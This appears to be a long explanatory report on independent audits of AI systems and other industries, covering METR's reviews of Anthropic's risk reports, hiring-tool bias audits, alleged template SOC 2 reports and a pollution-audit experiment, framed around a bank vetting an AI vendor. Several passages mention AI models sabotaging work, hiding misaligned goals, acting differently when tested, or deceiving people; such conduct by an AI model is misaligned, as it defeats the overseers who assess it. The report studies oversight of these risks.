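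METR reviewed the other part, on automated research, with access to the private report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

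Catastrophic risk could be low even if the models have crossed the threshold, because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises. When the two claims are checked separately, METR agrees that catastrophic risk is low, but the claim that the models have not crossed the threshold remains unverified. A single verdict of "low risk" would have hidden that the threshold claim was unverified.

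The private report also showed how a true public statement could mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally correct on that figure, but many readers would have assumed the speed-up was much further below two.

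Readers of the November assessment can check little of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details could help competitors move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

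In February, by contrast, Anthropic had redacted only five passages from its report on Opus 4.6, and METR reported that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. The deeper access in November therefore gave METR a better basis for its judgement but left outsiders less able to test it. By the standard in Chaudhury's study of public claims, they could not have verified much of the November assessment. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

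### Scoring companies on what they publish

Assessors without inside access can cover many more companies. In 2023, leading AI companies began making eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour.

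OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average across companies was 54% in the version of the study that Wang and colleagues published with AAAI, an AI research association, and 52% in the version on the NeurIPS conference website, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

Companies scored especially low on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. A company can protect its weights well while publishing almost nothing about how, so the study does not show that most companies store them carelessly. A company may have a security reason for saying little, but it could usually disclose that an outside firm had tested its defences without describing the defences themselves.

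A low score can therefore mean that the company lacks adequate protection or that it has protection it has not disclosed. An auditor inside the company could often tell which in a few days by reading the access rules and trying to bypass them. An assessor working from public documents can usually record only that the evidence is missing.

High scores can mislead too, because a company gets credit for behaviour it discloses, and its disclosures may be incomplete or out of date. The rubric could also reward a company for explaining its practices well, even if other companies have better ones. Such explanations have some value because the companies made their commitments to the public.

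The commitments can also change. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols", according to a third-party review. When a company weakens a promise, its score against the new wording could rise even if its practices stay the same or get worse. Anyone comparing scores from different years should first check that they measure the same promise. For the same reason, the bank's auditor should keep dated copies of every policy the vendor publishes.

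### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City has tried to make outside assessment compulsory through Local Law 144, which covers employers that use software to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

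The main calculation is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. Auditors also calculate ratios for categories of race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could obtain and publish an audit showing a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with the law, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

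Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find that was public in early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. Advocates, journalists, researchers and some of the auditors had argued that audits under the law did not evaluate hiring tools as a whole. A tool could select men and women at similar rates and still be useless at identifying good candidates.

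The number of missing audits is harder to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, even though nearly all of the 500 use hiring software. Some of the others may not have hired in New York City, or may use software that falls outside the legal definition. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the requirement doesn't apply or the company ignored it. Only the employer, or someone with the power to question it, can say how it uses the software.

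The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, is in a better position to find out. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the agency's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance and problems with how the agency handled complaints.

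The clearest evidence comes from New York, where state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers and vendors. The city had found one. A single company could account for several of the 17 instances, and nobody had yet established that any of them was a breach. Even if half turned out not to be breaches, the city would still have missed most of the problems.

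Outside assessors disagreed about the same companies, apparently mainly because some looked more carefully than others. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe limited proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of bias audits. They report that the city agency committed to adopting most of the state comptroller's 13 recommendations.

### What inside access added

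| Assessment | What the assessor used | Main result | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 pilot | Unredacted report, written answers, one staff interview | Sabotage risk is low | Three significant issues; effective compute estimates |
| METR, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Whether the model could hide misaligned goals; the limit of its abilities |
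| METR, Mythos 5 | API access and a little extra information | The model probably can't automate research projects lasting weeks | The limit of its abilities |
| METR, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Catastrophic risk was low | Whether models had crossed the early warning threshold |
| Wang and colleagues | Public disclosures by 16 companies | Average score of 52–54% | Whether companies had measures they did not disclose |
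| New York State Comptroller | The city's complaint handling and compliance reviews | Enforcement was ineffective | Whether 17 potential breaches were real |

Access helped METR most by letting it ask follow-up questions. One led Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure. METR also learned from private figures how close the company was to a factor of two. Neither discovery changed METR's agreement that the risk was low. Access mattered less for the survey, because METR found the original answers in a document that Anthropic had already published. An outsider could have found the same discrepancy by comparing two long documents.

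METR also withdrew or softened several criticisms of the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic answered its questions. A critic without that access would have had to leave those criticisms in place, and readers might have mistaken gaps in the report for faults in the model.

More access did not always make the answer clearer. In June 2026, METR was uncertain about Mythos 5 partly because it knew too little. In November, it had far more evidence on automated research, but its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both uncertain how to interpret much of it. The bank is unlikely to have this trouble with its £1,000 approval limit, because one unapproved payment over the limit is enough to show that the requirement was not met. It could easily have trouble with a requirement such as "the assistant treats vulnerable customers well", because two experts might read the same 50 chats and disagree.

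### How often was a claim false?

METR rated 31 claims in its reviews of the pilot and the first Opus 4.6 report. It agreed with 23, mostly agreed with seven and was uncertain about one, although 13 of the 31 had at least one significant issue.

METR's "agree" meant that it believed a claim after considering Anthropic's evidence and other sources, including its own tests, which is different from verifying the claim. METR could agree that Opus 4 posed little risk without being able to verify the compute estimates, because the model's limited abilities also suggested that the risk was low. The bank's auditor has a stricter job and can't mark the approval step verified just because they believe it works.

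The statements that were wrong, or probably wrong, were narrower. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure is the clearest example. Anthropic's test of whether Opus 4.6 could work unnoticed probably overstated the model's ability and so made it look more dangerous than it was. The public statement about research speed was technically accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two.

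A rate of false claims would mean little for the other assessments. Wang and colleagues mostly measured disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a company lied. Most employers without a published bias audit had made no claim to check. The New York comptroller came closest to finding outright failures, but identified only potential breaches.

Many of AI companies' safety claims concern rare events or the absence of hidden behaviour, which an assessor can seldom prove or disprove. Assessors tend to judge such claims "probably right" or "not well supported", so these findings don't show that the companies' safety claims are nearly always true. By contrast, if Anthropic had claimed that it logged every model action, METR might have disproved the claim in an afternoon by finding a missing entry.

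### Who had to act

Several of METR's recommendations to Anthropic were specific enough to check later. After reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from about 10% of use to nearly all of it. It also asked that important automated reviews use several models and that people check the results, so that one model's blind spot would not decide the outcome.

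Anthropic responded within weeks to METR's criticism of its argument. But the changes METR listed after the March revision were all to the report, so an assessor would need to return to see whether Anthropic had expanded the monitoring itself.

It was not obvious who at Anthropic should address some of METR's points. The company's argument about Opus 4.6 depended partly on how other organisations used its models. METR wanted Anthropic to state as a condition that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic could add that condition to its report, but other developers would partly determine whether it stayed true.

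The comptroller was the most explicit about who should act, addressing 13 recommendations to one agency, which replied. The Belfer Center's study of AI evaluations suggests that such a clear public response is unusual. To close the finding, state auditors could review another group of companies and check whether the city now finds roughly the same problems as they do.

Scores based on public documents are less useful to companies deciding what to improve. A company that scores 17% for protecting its weights might need better security, a better description of the security it has, or both. The rubric can show which disclosure is missing, but someone at the company has to work out which of these it needs.

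### Which assessments become public

The bank cannot use these results to estimate how often vendors' claims hold up in general, because published assessments are not a random sample. All the METR reviews described here concern Anthropic, which invited them. A developer that expected embarrassing findings could invite no one and would not appear in the figures. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Anthropic held a veto over at least two of METR's 2026 reviews, although METR published both.

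Selection affects the New York audits as well. An employer that received a very low impact ratio could avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law had never covered it. The audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected may therefore make the tools used across the city look better than they are. The 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had all volunteered for the White House commitments, which many smaller vendors had no chance to join.

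Selection can also make findings worse than average, because state auditors and independent researchers often choose subjects where they already suspect problems. These biases are unlikely to cancel out. Even if they did, the findings may not apply to the bank's vendor, a small firm that rents its model, because none of these assessments examined a firm like that.

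## Why does a report with no unresolved findings need scrutiny?

METR, New York's state auditors and the researchers who scored AI companies on their public disclosures all left something unresolved. Suppose the bank receives an audit of its assistant in which the auditor marked all 20 requirements verified. Most systems with that many requirements probably fall short somewhere. The vendor may be very good, but an auditor who hardly looked would have reported the same results.

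### How likely is a clean report to be right?

If each of the 20 requirements has a 90% chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are met is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Roughly seven in eight such systems would therefore have at least one shortfall.

Now suppose there are two kinds of auditor, equally common, and the bank can't tell them apart. When a system has shortfalls, a diligent auditor misses all of them 10% of the time and a lax one 80% of the time. Neither ever reports a shortfall that isn't there. All these numbers are invented, but they make it possible to count what would happen in 1,000 audits:

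| | Diligent auditor | Lax auditor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that meet all 20 requirements | 61 | 61 | 122 |
| Systems with at least one shortfall | 439 | 439 | 878 |
| Failing systems that get a clean report | 44 | 351 | 395 |
| All clean reports | 105 | 412 | 517 |

Only 122 of the 517 clean reports are right, or about 24%. If the bank knows that its auditor is diligent, the figure is 61 out of 105, or 58%. A clean report also raises the chance that the bank's auditor is lax from 50% to about 80%, because lax auditors wrote 412 of the 517.

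The report is still evidence in the vendor's favour, because it raises the chance that the system meets every requirement from 12% to 24%. But that evidence is much weaker than a reader might infer from 20 "verified" labels.

In general, if *a* is the chance that all the requirements are met and *m* is the average chance that an auditor misses every shortfall, a clean report is right with probability a / (a + (1 − a)m). In this example, that is 0.122 / (0.122 + 0.878 × 0.45), or 24%.

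The chance that a system meets every requirement depends heavily on the vendor. It also depends on whether shortfalls cluster, which they usually do, since people who forget to write an incident procedure may well forget to rehearse it too. Suppose four vendors in five are careful and meet each requirement 99% of the time, while the fifth is careless and meets each one only 54% of the time. The average is 90%, but far more systems meet the whole list than if every vendor met each requirement 90% of the time.

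| Assumption about the 20 requirements | All met, before the audit | Clean report is right | Clean report is right, auditor known to be diligent | Auditor is lax, given a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 90% each | 12% | 24% | 58% | 80% |
| Independent, 95% each | 36% | 55% | 85% | 67% |
| Independent, 99% each | 82% | 91% | 98% | 54% |
| Careful and careless vendors, 90% on average | 65% | 81% | 95% | 57% |
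| All 20 met together or not at all, 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 52% |

So the 24% figure doesn't measure the reliability of real clean reports. A buyer can believe a clean report from an unknown auditor if they have good reason to think the vendor is strong, but not if they know nothing about either the vendor or the auditor.

The calculation also assumes that an auditor is as likely to miss ten shortfalls as one, which is doubtful. If a diligent auditor instead misses each shortfall independently 10% of the time, and a lax one 80%, the 24% rises to 30% and the 58% to 80%. The chance that the auditor is lax barely changes, at 81%.

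### When more good news lowers confidence

A longer run of good results can make each result less believable. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, showed that unanimous evidence for a hypothesis can reduce confidence in it if there is a small chance that the whole process has failed. In examples from archaeology, legal evidence and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography, they found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

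The same effect appears with the bank's list. Suppose one auditor in a hundred marks every requirement verified without checking, and the other 99 never make a mistake. Each requirement has an independent 90% chance of being met. If the auditor reports on only the £1,000 approval limit and marks it verified, the bank can be 99.9% sure that the limit works. If the auditor marks 20 requirements verified and reports no failures, there is an 8% chance that this is the auditor who didn't check. With 40 requirements the chance is 41%, and with 60 it is 85%. At 60, confidence in the approval limit has fallen to 91.5%, close to the 90% the bank started with. A single genuine finding on any requirement would have shown that the auditor was checking.

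Clustered shortfalls weaken this effect too, because a careful vendor could honestly get 60 good results.

The auditor's other reports are informative for the same reason. In the original example, if the same auditor also gives a clean report on an unrelated system of the same kind, the chance that the auditor is lax rises from 80% to 94%.

### Eight ways a report becomes clean

A report can end up with no unresolved findings honestly or dishonestly, and the reader usually sees only the result. For each way this can happen, the table gives an example at the bank and the sign it tends to leave.

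| Route | Example | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Real compliance | Staff answer every alarm within ten minutes, weekends included | Each row has its own evidence, date and version, and the auditor describes what they tried that didn't break the system |
| Fixes before publication | The auditor finds a privacy leak, the vendor repairs it, and the auditor tests again | A list of closed findings with retest dates; if someone has removed the list, an unexplained gap between the tests and the report |
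| Narrow scope | The audit covers the chat window but not the payment tool | The system in the scope paragraph is smaller than the one the bank bought |
| Easy criteria | The auditor checks that staff answer alarms within a day | Thresholds come only from the vendor's policy, or there are no numbers |
| "Not tested" rows left out | The row on training data has gone | Fewer rows than the contract or last year's report, or numbering that jumps from 6 to 8 |
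| Findings recast as recommendations | "The bank may wish to consider weekend cover" | A recommendation that describes a requirement failing |
| Untested assertions | The vendor says it deletes chats after 90 days, and the auditor writes that down | "Management confirmed", with only policies and interviews as evidence |
| Fabrication | Nobody ran the tests | Details that don't fit the vendor, or wording that also appears in other companies' reports |

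A report may have no unresolved findings because the vendor has fixed the problems the auditor found. This is a good result, and arguably the main purpose of an audit. If the auditor keeps the closed findings in the report, with what went wrong and what the retest showed, the reader has evidence that the checking was real. Vendors sometimes want this history deleted because it looks untidy, but deleting it makes the report less convincing.

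Several of the other routes to a report with no unresolved findings can be innocent. The bank may have asked for a narrow audit because it had already tested the payment tool. Recommendations are normal, and an auditor can fairly suggest clearer alarm messages even though staff answered every alarm in time. The reader has to check whether the auditor made a recommendation where the verdict should have been "not met".

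Some ways of producing a clean report leave almost no trace in the finished document. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about AI evaluations rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. A competent forger would also vary the wording. A report with none of these signs may therefore still be wrong, so it makes sense to check a row that should have been difficult. In the bank's earlier audit, nobody knew how to establish that the assistant behaves the same when it isn't being tested. If a new report marks that row verified, the auditor has either found a new method or lowered the standard.

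### The allegations against Delve

A 2026 dispute over security audits shows what readers can and can't learn from clean reports. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for audits, including the ones accountants carry out for SOC 2 reports. Several of its clients sell AI products. SOC 2 doesn't test whether a model behaves safely, but an AI vendor may well give a buyer a SOC 2 report.

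In March 2026 a former client of Delve, working with people at other client companies, accused it of faking compliance. The anonymous Substack post *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company gave clients invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. Delve denies the allegations, which are unproven.

*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's newspaper The Tech, reported the accusations, the founders' denial and Delve's quiet removal from the directory of Y Combinator, the accelerator that had backed it. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were moving to rival platforms. These consequences of the dispute don't establish that the accusations are true, since backers and customers may leave a company because of the publicity alone.

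The more useful evidence is a set of leaked documents, most of them draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and searched them for particular sentences. One sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical one about security policies appeared in 492. Corporate Compliance Insights summarised the allegation as 493 of 494 reports being nearly identical. That goes slightly further than the count, which covers individual sentences, although DeepDelver also describes the tests and conclusions as identical.

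Shared sentences in the description of a company's systems are a weak sign of fabrication. The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were of the kind known as Type II, in which the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period, here about three months. DeepDelver says that all 259 listed the same four controls as impossible to test:

- Handling of security incidents, because there had been no incidents.
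- Announcing changes to key staff, because there had been no significant changes.
- Deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves, because no customer had left.
- Holding insurance against cyberattacks, because there had been no cyber incidents.

Any of the first three could be true of a small company. An auditor can't watch a firm respond to an incident that never happened, and is right to record that. But it is odd for the same to be true of all 259 clients. Even if each client had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that every client did so would be only about 7%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be about one in 700 billion.

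The insurance result doesn't make sense, because an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by reading the policy, whether or not anyone has attacked the company. A buyer could have noticed this from one report, without knowing about the other 258.

The result on staff changes would also have misled a quick reader. It began with "No exceptions noted", followed by an explanation that nobody could test the control. That requirement is unverified under the statuses used for the bank's audit, but a reader who counts exceptions would count it as a pass.

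In another report that DeepDelver describes, the company said that its audit covered all five SOC 2 categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), but the report listed only security tests. Anyone could have seen the mismatch by comparing the scope paragraph with the list of tests.

### What Delve's reply explains

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* gives an innocent explanation for the documents. The company says it provides a draft for the customer to edit, licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and only the auditors issue the final report. Compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards, so, Delve says, "the overlap in structure and language across reports is expected". It also says its pre-filled board minutes and policies are starting points for customers to change, not evidence.

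If hundreds of small software companies adopt the same controls, their reports should describe the controls in much the same words. But shared controls don't explain why none of 259 companies lost a customer, unless the conclusions in the drafts were placeholders that the auditors later replaced.

The placeholder explanation is possible, and anyone who has a client's final report can check it by comparing that report with the leaked draft. DeepDelver claims to have compared drafts with final reports from clients' websites and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver also says some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its business. If the final reports do match the drafts, the placeholder explanation is wrong for those clients.

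Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later gave a fuller response in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and that it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, halting automation that touched audit work, and offering free re-audits. Kaushik also accused an attacker of buying the product under false pretences, copying internal data, and building a smear campaign from "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context".

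It is fair to object that the post's screenshots could be cherry-picked, but that objection is weaker against counts over the whole leaked set. That set may still be unrepresentative, since Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers. If someone did steal the documents, the theft alone wouldn't change their contents, but the thief could have altered some of them.

If the documents are genuine and the final reports match them, the conclusions about those four controls probably came from a template rather than from testing. That wouldn't show that any client's security was bad, so the clients' requirements should change from "verified" to "unverified" rather than to "not met". The free re-audits could help show whether clients meet the requirements if the new auditors design their own tests. But a client that passes now may have fixed its problems since the old report, so a pass wouldn't show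 that the old report was right.

### Comparing several reports

Accountants had worried about template reports before the accusations against Delve. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, on certain high-volume providers: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". Schellman competes with those providers, so O'Brien has a commercial reason to criticise them, but the claim is easy to test by comparing their reports.

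The AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, has since told its peer reviewers to run much the same test when they inspect other accountants' firms. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm's SOC 2 audits don't meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures are identical because the firm hasn't responded to each client's own risks. The AICPA warns that looking at one audit is often not enough to detect this. Where the risk seems high, peer reviewers, who are accountants themselves, may select several audits, often about five, from different partners at the firm and compare the reports with one another and with those from earlier years.

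A buyer assessing a single vendor usually can't compare its SOC 2 report with others by the same audit firm, because SOC 2 reports are confidential. But a bank with 50 software suppliers probably already has several reports by the same firm, filed in different departments, and someone could compare them in an afternoon.

AI auditing has no established equivalent of peer review. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until one exists, buyers will have to do more of the comparing themselves.

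### When a clean report is sound

Some systems do meet all their requirements. The bank's vendor might be in its fourth year of audits, with the same product, a stable list and a record of closing whatever the auditor found. Its staff may have run every test before the auditor arrived. Such a vendor resembles the one in the 99% row of the table, where a clean report is right 91% of the time even if the buyer knows nothing about the auditor. Rejecting its clean report would be a mistake, and an expensive one for a small vendor that has to pay for a second audit.

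A short list of simple requirements is also much easier to meet. If a vendor has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it will meet all five 59% of the time, and a report with no unresolved findings from an unknown auditor will be correct about 76% of the time.

Expecting a minimum number of findings would be even worse. If buyers distrusted any report with fewer than three, auditors would report three, even if they had to include trivial faults such as an undated policy, a misspelt job title or a log kept in the wrong folder. A vendor might even leave an easy fault in place for the auditor to find. These findings would waste the vendor's time and make a careless audit look careful. In the earlier example, one genuine finding proved that the auditor had looked, but a finding can prove this only when nobody has a reason to invent one.

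So neither a high nor a low number of findings is a good measure of an audit. Readers of a clean report should look at the evidence behind it and accept the result if the evidence is good. If the auditor made 3,000 varied payments and can produce the logs, the approval limit is verified to the standard the bank set, and it makes no difference that the other 19 rows are verified too. Sean Linton, who chairs an AICPA working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about securing data don't want findings but see them as a chance to improve. Buyers could encourage this attitude by not holding closed findings against the vendor.

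### Questions for the reader of a clean report

A reader can't investigate every report this closely. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises matching the effort to the vendor's risk, including the amount and kind of data it handles. It also warns that buyers may accept reports without checking their scope or method, or assume that a SOC 2 report describes security in real time. For an assistant that can move customers' money, the bank should ask at least the questions below. It should ask them in writing, as DeepDelver advises Delve's clients to do, so that it has a record of the answers.

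1. *What did the auditor leave out?* Compare the rows with the contract and with last year's report. Every missing row needs a reason, and every "not tested" needs to be visible.
2. *Does the system in the report match the one in use?* Check the version, the tools and the dates.
3. *Where did each pass mark come from?* If all of them came from the vendor's own policy, ask which would change under the bank's contract.
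4. *Which findings did the auditor raise before the final version?* A good answer lists each one with the change the vendor made and the result of the retest. If there were none, ask what the auditor tried.
5. *Which rows depend only on documents or on what the vendor said?* The Journal of Accountancy notes that rushed or overly automated reports may lean too heavily on the client's word. Ask for a test of the most important of these rows.
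6. *Which rows could nobody test?* Look for them among the passes. If no incident occurred during the audit, a drill could still show how staff respond.
7. *Does any recommendation describe a failure?* If so, ask why the requirement isn't marked "not met".
8. *Do the details belong to this vendor?* Pick three facts, such as a staff change, a customer who left and an outage, and see whether the report agrees with them. Then compare its wording with other reports by the same firm.
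9. *Who did the work, and how long did it take?* The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) treats the hours spent on SOC 2 audits as a risk factor. Two people can't test 20 requirements properly in a morning. For an accounting firm, ask for its latest peer review as well.
10. *When did this auditor last leave a finding open, for any client?* Client names can stay confidential. If the auditor has published 50 reports and can't think of one, the bank should repeat a few of the most important tests itself before it switches on payments.

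## Do payment and control over publication change what auditors report?

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied the firms that check factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Where plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. Independent testers repeated the readings and found that only 41% did. Even if every plant within the limit received a pass, more than half of the passes were wrong.

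### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat introduced yearly audits of high-pollution plants in 1996, with rules that looked strict on paper. The state regulator recertified each audit team every two years. A team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

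Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and randomly selected about half of them for a different system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
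- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings agreed with the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of those plants without warning the auditors. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limits, across all the pollutants compared.

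| Who chose and paid the auditor | According to the auditors | According to the rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 85% | 56% |
| The researchers, using the central fund | 67% | 62% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%, but a suspicious number of readings for suspended particles still fell just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So the improvement didn't come from switching to more honest firms.

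Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations once the reports became more accurate, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their waste water. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants could pick lenient ones. If the researchers assigned auditors but nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could secretly pay its auditor.

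### How far does this carry over to AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, though they believe all third-party audit markets have the same conflict of interest. The bank's vendor could behave like a Gujarat textile mill. It can hire a different auditor next year, and other vendors may hear which auditors are easy to please.

Rechecking is harder in AI. A second team can repeat 3,000 test payments if the vendor has kept the tested version, but the upstream developer may have changed the model within days. Many of the most important conclusions about frontier models are judgements, such as METR's view that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, so a second team's disagreement wouldn't show that the first had been dishonest.

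More honest reports might also have less effect in AI than they did in Gujarat, where the regulator could shut a plant down. Few findings about AI models carry any penalty, and the Belfer Center study found that most of the serious ones drew no specific public response.

Fees also matter less for some AI evaluators. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, though it could still lose access to the next model.

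The experiment is less informative about control over publication, because the audit reports went straight to the regulator. But in a typical year about three in ten plants filed no report. Some had closed or didn't need an audit, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding filing under the old system. Not filing is a crude form of control over publication, and such control can mislead readers even when every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors write 100 accurate reports, of which 40 are unfavourable, and vendors block 30 of those. Readers see 10 unfavourable reports out of 70 and conclude that about 14% of systems have serious problems, when the true figure is 40%.

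### Who decides what AI evaluators publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the companies' negotiations with evaluators, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

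Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that, according to the same sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

The companies worried most that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work, which would probably make other employees less candid. Another was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That would protect secrets but reduce an already small supply of evaluators. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

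Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when the cuts were large.

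Anthropic has a fair point that a new evaluator may misunderstand its systems, but it could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft. A right to approve the report is editorial control, which Amodei had said evaluators shouldn't be under. OpenAI's position is more consistent with its promise, although how consistent depends largely on what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

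Looser terms seem possible. Stan describes a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

The clearest sign of where OpenAI's talks ended up is the list of terms that Transluce published in November. Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions:

- OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything that an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so this could cover a great deal. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.
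- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one.

If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives people, the public won't read about it in the report, but a board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This safeguard is useful if the committee acts on what it reads, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether it has.

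OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to the principles that Constantin reported in September. This is sensible for a weakness that criminals could exploit. But without a deadline, a delay can block publication indefinitely, so the contract should set a date after which the evaluator may publish even if the company hasn't fixed the problem.

### What employees can tell evaluators

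An evaluator can have full editorial control and still publish a mild report because nobody told it about the problem. A company must be able to discipline employees who mishandle secrets, but even a justified dismissal could make others nervous about answering an evaluator's questions. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators but doesn't explicitly ask them to protect employees who talk to evaluators. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators in its November pilot can ask the company for a statement about what they have learned informally. This lets them use what they hear, although the request might reveal who told them. Companies could reduce the risk for employees by writing down in advance what they may discuss with an evaluator.

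### Publishing the contract terms

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for these pressures. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. If readers know that an evaluator couldn't write about unreleased models, they won't take its silence as evidence that it found no problems.

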